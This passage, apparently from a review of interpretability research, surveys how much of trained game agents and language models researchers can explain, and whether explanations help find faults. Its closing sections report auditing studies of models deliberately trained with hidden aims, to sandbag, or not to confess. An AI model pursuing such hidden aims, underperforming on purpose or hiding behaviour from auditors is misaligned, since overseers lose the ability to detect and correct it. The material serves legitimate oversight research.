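Developers can also save checkpoints and study how the network changed between them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) defines developmental interpretability as research into how a network's mechanisms form, change and settle during training. Most of this work concerns language models. In one study of 34 models, every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier text after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The jump coincided with the formation of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

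A sudden jump in performance can come from gradual changes in many components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes controlled experiments where many attention heads gradually came to behave like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the jump. Conversely, Biderman and colleagues cite work in which particular skills improved abruptly while the overall curve remained smooth. A developer who saves checkpoints only when the overall score jumps could therefore miss important changes.

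Researchers have recently found stages in reinforcement learning too. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first, the agent learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way. It went straight to the cheese only in the last stage.

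The researchers explain these stages as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. Their measure of performance is regret, which is how far the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible. Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, written λ. Roughly, it is low if one can alter the weights in many ways without reducing the reward, and high if the weights have to be just right. They prove that an idealised learner with n episodes of experience favours policies for which this sum is small:

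n × regret + λ × log n

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.2 and a λ of 5, while a better but more complex policy has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 20. After 100 episodes, the sums are about 43 for the simple policy and 102 for the complex one, so the learner favours the simple policy. After 2,000 episodes, the sums are about 438 and 352, so the learner favours the complex policy. The preference switches at about 1,040 episodes. In the cheese experiment, regret fell sharply between stages while the estimate of λ rose, as the theory predicts.

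The agent's second stage is very similar to the CoinRun agent's failure. If training had stopped there, the agent would have run to the usual place and picked up the cheese only when it was on the way. The cheese agent's simpler policy often missed the reward, which created pressure for the policy to change. The CoinRun agent's levels created no such pressure. This comparison is suggestive, but the experiment used a very small environment, and ordinary training only resembles the idealised learner. A rise in λ also indicates that the policy has become more complex but does not show what the network now computes.

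Other records show changes that the reward curve does not. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) fits logical rules to an agent's behaviour throughout training. By this measure, the policies stabilised before the reward did. Hu and colleagues followed an agent in a driving simulator as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential experiences were those in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the situation. Later, they came from situations that resembled following a car. By the end, most influence scores were near zero and dominated by noise, so someone who kept only the last batch of experiences would probably find nothing in it to explain the habit.

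Checkpoints also let developers test for things that nobody thought of during training. A developer who had saved the CoinRun agent's checkpoints could move the coin, run each checkpoint, and see whether the agent had ever turned towards it.

### When a skill appears

Even with good checkpoints, it can be hard to say when a network acquired a skill. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) compares three common measures and argues that they need not agree: when the behaviour passes a threshold, when a simple classifier can read the relevant information from the network's internal activity, and when an analysis of the finished network suggests the skill arose. The model studied had 30 million weights and learned to follow chains of relations, such as "the employer of the sister of Ann". It was not a reinforcement learning agent, but anyone trying to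 determine when an agent acquired a skill would face the same problem.

One version of the model learned from symbols and another from sentences resembling English. The symbolic version needed 70 epochs (the study's unit of training time) to answer more than 95% of new three-step questions correctly, and the verbal version needed 13,055. The verbal version then mastered four-step questions in only 8 more epochs, though it had never answered more than 3 out of 40 of them correctly before that. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the difference could partly be luck. But an analysis of the finished models could not have revealed which had learned faster.

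Lam-Muir then trained classifiers to predict the answers to questions that the models still got wrong. On the verbal version, the classifier was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing among the 40 possible answers and 4.8% for a baseline that accounted for how common each answer was. On the symbolic version, it was right 10.2% of the time, against a baseline of 4.6%. So some information about the answer was present before the model could give it. The effect is weak, especially for the verbal version, and a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

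Lam-Muir found that the study's design made it impossible to track this hidden information through training. The classifier could use only questions that the model had not yet answered correctly, and questions left this group as the model improved. A rising or falling curve could therefore reflect a change in the network or just a change in the questions. No stretch of training had enough questions that stayed in the group throughout. Saving more checkpoints would not have solved this, because the problem came from how the study chose its questions.

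### The cost and limits of a full record

A full record is practical for a small agent. The CoinRun agent saw 200 million pictures of 12,288 bytes each, or about 2.5 terabytes without compression. Since the game generates its own levels, the pictures could instead be regenerated from the level numbers and the agent's actions, which would take about 200 megabytes at one byte per action. If the network has a million weights of four bytes each and the agent collects 16,384 steps per round, saving the network after each of the roughly 12,200 rounds would take 49 gigabytes.

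For a large language model, most of the storage a recording needs is for the weights. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, and its reinforcement learning takes 10,000 rounds, with 1,000 attempts per round and 20,000 tokens of text per attempt, at four bytes per token.

| | CoinRun agent | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 4 megabytes | 2 terabytes |
| A checkpoint after every round | 49 gigabytes | 20,000 terabytes |
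| All experiences | 2.5 terabytes | 0.8 terabytes |

If hard drives cost $20 per terabyte, storing a full set of checkpoints for the language model would cost $400,000, and storing every hundredth checkpoint would cost $4,000. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint also requires saving the training algorithm's running averages, which could multiply these figures several times. Checkpoints from the model's earlier training on text would add more. Even so, storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company that can afford to train such a model.

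Using the record takes much more computation than making it. Measuring the effect of each CoinRun level by leaving it out would require training 100,000 new agents for 200 million steps each, then repeating the work with other seeds to separate the level's effect from chance. Estimates that need less computation, like that of Liu and colleagues, are much less accurate.

The record also does not explain the agent on its own. It would let a developer reproduce the agent, test its earlier versions and check a hypothesis about how a behavior arose, but someone still has to come up with the hypothesis. ARC hopes that an algorithm running alongside training could build the explanation as it goes, but has not managed this for a realistic agent. Outsiders may have no record, since companies rarely share their checkpoints. An auditor who received one could check parts of it by rerunning the training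 from one checkpoint to the next, if the company also supplied the code and data.

Finally, a log contains only what happened, but attribution also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. For CoinRun, a researcher can find this out by removing an experience, restarting the game and letting the altered agent play on. If an agent learned by using live websites or talking to people, the log would contain the pages it visited and the replies it received, but nobody could go back and collect the ones it would have seen if it had acted differently.

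## How much of real trained agents has been explained

Researchers can examine the internals of a trained agent to see how much of it they can explain, with or without a record of its training. They have made the most progress with agents that play games, because anyone can restart a game and check a prediction. Nobody has completely explained any of the agents in this section, and the size of the unexplained part depends on how one measures it.

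### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

The most direct test is to predict the agent's behaviour from the explanation alone. The score needs a baseline, because a crude guess may also do well:

share explained = (explanation's score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts 90% of an agent's moves. If the agent moves right 85% of the time, always guessing "right" would be correct 85% of the time. The explanation then accounts for 5 of the remaining 15 percentage points, or a third.

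Another way to test an explanation is to switch off parts of the network. Switching off the parts it treats as unimportant should change nothing, while switching off the important ones should greatly damage the agent's performance. The result also depends on how researchers switch a part off. Setting its activity to zero can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, so the network may fail for reasons unrelated to what the part does. Some researchers therefore replace the part's activity with its activity from a different situation.

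A more demanding test is to edit the network so that, if the explanation is right, the agent will do a specific thing it would not otherwise have done. An edit based on a wrong explanation can easily break the network, but it is unlikely to produce the predicted behavior.

### A maze agent with more than one goal

Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied what this agent did when the cheese was elsewhere. Sometimes it went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The agent's network has 3.5 million weights.

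The researchers first tried to predict the agent's choice in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using only three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, they predicted 82.4% of the choices correctly. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances reduced the errors by about 38%. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent responds to cheese that looks close.

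Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. An image network's activity is arranged in channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the picture. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels, and eleven of them tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these eleven with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would have been zero if the channels had affected the agent only through the cheese's position.

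Changing a single number out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a place the researchers had chosen. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. They also traced only the goal of reaching the cheese. They identified no mechanism for the pull towards the corner, which would worry an overseer more.

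### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Some agents play it well even though their designers gave them no model of the game and no procedure for searching ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether one such agent had learned to plan anyway.

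The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square, if it ever did, and the direction from which it would next step onto that square. These probes did far better than probes that were given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, the arrows came to match its later behaviour more closely, as one would expect if it was still working on its plan.

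To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent, or a box, along the long one. Depending on the layer and the type of level, the agent solved the level by the long route in 56.2 to 98.8% of cases, compared with 4.1 to 33.7% after random edits of similar size. The weakest result, 56.2% against 31.5%, is only modest evidence, especially because the effects of the random edits varied a lot. But in the last layer, edits to the box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits, which is hard to explain unless the agent acts on the plan.

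So this agent plans, but Bush and colleagues could describe how it makes its plans only by watching the arrows spread. The pattern looked like a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

### How the agent builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the planning to the weights of another network of the same design. Theirs may be the closest thing to a full mechanistic account of a capable agent. The network has three layers with 32 channels each and runs through all three layers three times before every move. In many of the 96 channels, the researchers could read the plan without a probe. For example, a strong value on a square of a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

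The network updates these channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square and that let each square affect its neighbours. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The network detects boxes, targets and the agent in the picture, and starts short pieces of route beside them.
2. Kernels extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels let a route turn a corner, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.
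3. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a route from running on through them.
4. If a route hits a dead end, the negative value spreads back along it and erases its last steps. An alternative that had lost out earlier can then grow.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. Separate long-term channels store moves that are more than about ten steps away, so a box can cross a square now and another box can cross it in a different direction later.
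6. The network copies the box's route into channels for the agent's own movement, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. It then picks out the move at the agent's current square, and the final layer reads off that move.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested many of these steps separately. They classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Wiping what those channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other left both routes active. When the researchers forced the negative values at dead ends to be positive, the long-term channels failed to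 erase the route in 85.1% of the cases they examined. The short-term channels failed in only 48.9%, perhaps because negative values there also serve other functions.

The most impressive check of the account used boards larger than the 10 by 10 squares used in training. The agent could solve a zigzag level up to 15 squares wide but failed on bigger ones. According to the account, the routes faded as they got longer because training had made the kernels strong enough only for small boards. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide, though larger increases could make the plans chaotic. The network's final layer doesn't fit larger boards, so on these the researchers used a simple substitute that had matched its choice of move 77.9% of the time.

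They also found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained with different random seeds. This agreement was not guaranteed, since the cheetahs that Hussing and colleagues trained moved differently with each seed. Much of the account therefore seems to describe what this design learns from Sokoban, not just one set of weights. In the main network, the suppression between directions was in place after 19 million of 2 billion training steps, so a developer who saved the first checkpoint after 1% of training would not have seen it form.

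### What the Sokoban account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Their account also doesn't predict when the agent will leave one box half-way and start on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan in a way that neither the account nor good play explains. To simplify the analysis, they largely ignored one part of the network's memory, even though replacing that part's contents with their average cut performance by about 21%.

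Even the labelled channels carry information that their labels leave out. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the positions of objects and future moves. For the channels that carry the boxes' routes, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.66, so these facts account for roughly 44% of the variation. For channels that combine several directions, the correlation was 0.48, so they account for roughly 23%. These figures are minimums, because the prediction used simple yes-or-no facts, while the actual activity builds up gradually and includes routes the agent later rejects.

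How much of this agent has been explained therefore depends on the measure. Labels cover 78% of the channels but much less of the variation within them. The removal test doesn't give a percentage explained either, since the losses of 57.6% and 10.5% don't add up to 100%. The most informative figure would come from writing the whole account as a program and comparing its moves with the agent's, but Taufeeque and colleagues only tested the account piece by piece. The account is not behaviourally complete, because it can't predict when the agent will switch boxes, and it is not mechanistically complete, because some channels are unlabelled.

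### When different accounts pass the same test

More than one explanation can pass the same test. The Sokoban agent lost 0.1 points for every move in training, and it usually takes the shorter of two routes. This could be explained by a preference for short routes, but the account of its kernels suggests that it takes whichever route connects first. Both explanations fit most levels, because routes grow one square at a time and a shorter one normally connects sooner.

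Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two by inserting unfinished routes into the network's memory. When a 13-square route and a 7-square route each had two squares left to complete, the agent took the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it took the short one. The researchers could not have seen this in an ordinary level, because the agent never starts one with routes half-built.

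Similarly, probes and path channels in the same kind of network both predict where the agent will go, but the probes are less effective for changing what it does. When researchers tried to make the agent take a different action by changing its own planned movement, they succeeded 20.7% of the time with the probes and 53.2% of the time by editing the agent-movement channels directly. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also picked up channels that merely vary along with the plan. The gap was much smaller for the boxes' movement, where probes succeeded 82.5% of the time and direct edits 86.3%.

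Redundancy makes it even harder to find a single correct account. If a CoinRun network had two identical buzzsaw detectors, and either one were enough to trigger a jump, removing just one would change nothing. An account that mentioned only one detector would therefore pass the removal test, whichever one it mentioned. Simas's proof that there is exactly one smallest sufficient set of inputs requires that every combination of values can occur. That condition fails inside this network because the two detectors always agree.

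Researchers could catch this case by removing both detectors together, but they can't check every combination in a real network. Even the Sokoban agent's 96 channels have about 8 × 10^28 possible subsets. This kind of redundancy does occur in trained agents, such as the maze agent, which has eleven cheese channels and others still unidentified.

### Human concepts, and new ones, in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is a much stronger player in a much harder game. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studies only the network, so it does not try to explain the whole player.

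Researchers used probes to look in AlphaZero's network for ideas people already have about chess. They took some of these ideas from a conventional chess program and programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. The probes could recover many of them from the network's activity in positions from human games, though AlphaZero had not been trained on human games. Its evaluations also came to weigh the pieces in roughly the proportions chess books give.

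Probes alone can't show that the network uses these concepts. Most of the concepts became easier to detect through the first half of the network, then levelled off or became harder to detect. The later layers were doing something else, perhaps choosing the move. The researchers searched those layers for patterns with an automatic method but couldn't explain most of what it found. They describe their results as "far from a complete understanding". Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another strong chess network, where probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in the early layers and only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones.

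Shared concepts also leave some of AlphaZero's choices unexplained. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts today consider about equally good. The network from one training run gave the first reply a probability of 92.8%, while the network from another gave it 5.5% and favored the second. Both networks played superbly, but knowing the chess ideas they share would not be enough to predict which reply each would choose.

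Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people don't have. They compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in a position with continuations it rejected, and searched for a simple direction in the network's activity along which the preferred one always scored higher. They kept a direction only if examples of it could teach a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero to play such positions better, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those directions fitted human games too well to count as new.

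Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score, the share of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move, rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. With four players and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, some of the change could easily be luck. Schut and colleagues also admit that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule this out.

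If the improvement is real, the grandmasters received an unusual kind of explanation. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the researchers' attempts to describe the concepts in words are tentative. One concept involves provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later, sometimes by giving up the queen. Páez holds that people show understanding through successful use, and by that standard the grandmasters had understood something that no one could state. But a handful of teachable ideas is a tiny part of how AlphaZero plays, and nobody has estimated the size of that part.

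### The weakness that nobody saw in KataGo

KataGo, a Go program trained in a similar way to AlphaZero, appeared in 2019 and plays far better than any person. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it for years to analyse their games when Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat it almost every time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They did this by training an opponent solely to defeat KataGo, not by studying how KataGo worked. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

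The opponent plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo that considered 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

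Before this, "KataGo judges accurately which groups of stones are safe" would have seemed a good explanation of its strength, and it would have passed almost any test based on normal games. If such rings came up in one position out of 10,000, an explanation that was wrong about all of them would score only 0.01 percentage points lower. The same caution applies to the probes for AlphaZero's concepts, because their scores are averages over positions from human games.

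Once they had the attack, Wang and colleagues looked for why it worked by comparing positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. A few channels in the network's 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. This is a promising lead, but it does not yet explain the mechanism, and they found it only because they knew from the attack which positions to compare.

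The weakness was hard to remove even after it was known. KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, and one of the retrained versions then won all 50 games against the original opponent. After further training, the opponent won 47% of games against that version when KataGo considered 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), new opponents won 65% of games against a version from December 2023. One of them won 56% against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo considered 65,536 positions per move.

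Knowing that KataGo misjudges rings was therefore enough for a person to beat it, but not enough for its developers to repair it. The account of the Sokoban agent was more useful because it identified which weights to change. Nobody had a comparable account of KataGo before the attack, so we can't tell whether one would have revealed the flaw. But the case is a reason not to trust an explanation just because it has fitted years of ordinary play.

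### Language-model agents

Researchers have explained much less of the language models that now act through tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. It warns that the gap may widen as models grow. It lists incompleteness, scale and how to evaluate explanations among the open problems.

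By mid-2024, researchers could use sparse autoencoders on models with billions of weights. These autoencoders divide a model's activity into parts that researchers can use to describe it, but the parts don't explain how the model uses that activity. The method can also produce different parts when researchers rerun it with a different random seed, which the review lists as one of its known problems.

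We can measure how much such a description leaves out by rebuilding the model's activity from the parts, replacing the original activity with the rebuilt version, and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model's average error is 2.0 bits per token normally, 2.2 with the rebuilt activity, and 7.0 with the activity deleted. The parts then recover 96% of the performance lost by deleting the activity. But if the baseline is instead a much smaller model with an error of 2.5, they recover only 60% of the larger model's advantage. The missing 0.2 bits could include much of what makes the larger model worth worrying about. A method like the one ARC is working on might one day give a better measure, but so far it works only on random networks.

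Explanations of particular mechanisms in language models also tend to be narrow. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that these models are far more complex than the Sokoban network, but the algorithms researchers have explained in them are mostly simpler. The most extensive work they cite, on one of Anthropic's Claude models, contains many explanations, but each holds only for the prompt it came from. Their own explanation of the Sokoban network is based on its weights, so it applies to every Sokoban level.

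Even a good explanation of one prompt covers very little of what an agent does. The Sokoban network performs nine layers of computation per move, or 900 in a level that takes 100 moves. Tracing one attempt at a task by a language model with 60 layers that writes 20,000 tokens would mean following 1.2 million layers of computation, each much larger than a layer of the Sokoban network. An explanation would also have to distinguish what the model learned through rewards from what it had already learned by predicting text.

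The Sokoban network was also easier to study because its channels keep the layout of the board. A plan to push a box along a corridor appears as a visible line of activity along that corridor. A language model's plan to edit a file or search a website has no such spatial layout, so researchers would have to find out how the model represents the plan before they could explain how it makes one.

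## Whether partial explanations help find faults in agents

Today's explanations of capable language-model agents leave out nearly everything the model does. If partial explanations are enough for oversight, an overseer should still be able to use one to find an agent's faults. Researchers have tested this on agents with known faults or aims by checking whether people, or other AI systems, identify those faults or aims more often with an explanation than without one.

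### Seeing more than is there

People easily credit an agent with skills it doesn't have. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by moving along the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to hide until enemies had passed, or to dodge them. But when the researchers removed one enemy, which should have made the game easier, the agent played significantly worse on average, and it did worse still when they removed more. They concluded that the agent had no robust strategy and was using the enemies as signals for what to do next.

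Researchers can make the same mistake with saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and a saliency map can light up around it, which seems to support the claim. If the claim is right, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when someone moves it. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks from left to right, the pattern around the tunnel changed. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, which researchers must then test by changing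 the game.

### Early experiments with people

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people with no training in AI. The agent controlled a tank in a simple war game and chose what to attack at 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice before seeing it. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

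The group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. But when predicting its behavior, the group with both made the worst predictions of any group at three of the 14 points, apparently because they had too much information to deal with, while the group with neither made the best.

The agent also had a real fault in its estimates. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because during training it had sometimes attacked friends at random to explore. Only eight of the 124 participants showed signs of noticing this. All eight had seen the reward bars, so the bars probably helped, but most people who saw them still missed the fault. The study did not measure confidence.

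Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked 133 people to compare three Pacman agents trained with different rewards. Some watched clips of important moments, chosen by a version of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, and others watched clips chosen at random. People who saw the important moments picked the better agent in 2.1 of three comparisons on average, compared with 1.63 for those who saw random clips, which is hardly more than the 1.5 expected from guessing. Those who saw the important moments were also better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy.

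Adding saliency maps to the clips did not significantly improve participants' performance in either task. Participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers, so many may have ignored them. Confidence differed little between the groups.

The most encouraging early result came from a direct test of fault-finding in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson et al., 2021). Sixty people watched two agents play Space Invaders, one of which could not see its own ship. Half the participants then saw counterfactual images, made by a neural network, of how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. In these images, the faulty agent's ship never moved.

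From the video alone, 17 of these 30 people (57%) picked out the faulty agent, and nobody could say what was wrong with it. After seeing the images, 27 (90%) picked it out and 60% named the fault.

The other 30 people saw real frames from the game instead of generated ones. For each original frame, the researchers searched 25 million frames for the closest one in which the agent acted differently, but the closest was often not very close. Correct answers fell from 19 to 14. That fall could be chance, but it makes it unlikely that the first group improved just because they looked twice. The generated images were more useful than the real frames, even though they were slightly blurred and sometimes lost small objects. Every participant in both groups said the explanations were useful, including those who did worse with them.

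Druce and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and performance when they tried to correct people's impressions of the Amidar agent. Their display showed how wrong the agent's value estimates were, how far the current situation was from anything in its training, and how the agent would do if someone altered the board. In a study with 18 people, those with the display rated the system's interface as significantly more useful than those without it, but were only slightly better at predicting how the agent would perform. The paper's abstract reports a significant increase in trust, but the test it describes just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058).

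### Identifying an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could use explanations to identify an agent's goal, which is closer to what an overseer of the CoinRun agent would want to know. The researchers trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

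| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the video let people identify each of the four goals clearly more often than they would have by guessing. Most of the reward forecast's advantage over guessing came from the goal of losing a life, which people could recognise from the minus signs because it was the only goal with negative rewards. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

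People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers based on the description of the next action, yet only about 28% of those answers were right. They also rated that description almost as easy to understand as the video, which was nearly twice as effective, so asking them which explanation they preferred would have revealed little about which one worked.

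The study had no group that just watched the agent play, so it can't show how much of the video's success came from matching the clip to the situation. Any few seconds of play might have worked as well. The typical participant spent only about 14 minutes on the survey, and several people found the instructions confusing. Engineers who knew the methods and took more time might do better, but they would still need a way to tell when their confidence was misplaced.

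### Audits of models with hidden aims

Language models are harder to judge by watching them, because a model can behave well in most conversations and still have a habit or aim that its developers would want to know about. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and another group, which doesn't know the aim, tries to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with four teams. They had trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models are the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found this aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

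The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders. Their success is good evidence that incomplete explanations can expose a hidden aim, but weaker evidence for any one method, because the teams that could look inside the model could also search its training data, and only one team could do neither.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sparse autoencoders and some other internal methods looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the auditing game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They caution that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game. The game also had only one auditing team and ten models, too few to show how often such an audit would succeed.

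*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of human auditors to get more reliable numbers. The agent investigated 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. Half of the models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained all of them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was correct.

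The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. It used a second model to write many varied text openings, had the target continue them, and gave the investigator the results. This kind of tool brought no improvement when the investigator had to write the openings itself.

Five tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. An explanation can also contain the right information without helping its user. Some tools produced informative results, but the investigator sometimes neglected the tool, couldn't separate the useful output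 from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a guess about the behaviour.

### What the test models' training changes

Some of AuditBench's models might have been harder to audit because their behaviour was better hidden inside the network, or just because they showed it less often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these possibilities in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A "model organism" here is a model that researchers have trained to have a fault so that they can study it.

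They chose three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven methods to train each habit into small models with about a billion weights. Some models learned from sample conversations, some from documents, and some from pairs of answers in which the better answer showed the habit. The researchers tried each kind of training data with and without unrelated data mixed in.

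The seventh method was meant to be more realistic. The researchers repeated a late stage of the model's original training with some of the data changed to fit the habit, instead of adding the habit to a finished model. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, usually to within six percentage points.

This produced 61 models, and distillation produced another 96. In distillation, a model of a different design learned the habit from conversations written either by a model that had it or by one told to act it out.

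The researchers then tried several tools on the models, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An AI investigator that didn't know the habit used the oracle's answers to guess it. It was right 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models, but only 16.3% for those distilled from a trained model. When the teacher had learned its habit from pairs of answers, the figure was 5.6%. The more realistic method also gave low scores, averaging 10.8%.

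Two models that show a habit equally often can differ greatly in how easily a tool detects it, depending on how they acquired it. No training method consistently made habits the easiest to detect. The ranking changed with the habit, the tool and the underlying model, and mixing in unrelated data sometimes made a habit easier to find. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference for the one habit tested.

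This seriously weakens the case for trusting a tool because it works on one set of test models. Marks and colleagues' teams did find a hidden aim, but they studied only one model with one course of training, so their success rate can't be assumed to hold for a fault that arises by accident. The scores in such tests are more likely to be too high than too low, since the realistic method usually made habits harder to find. The tools also worked best when a model could be compared with a copy that lacked the habit, and an overseer looking for an accidental fault usually has no such copy.

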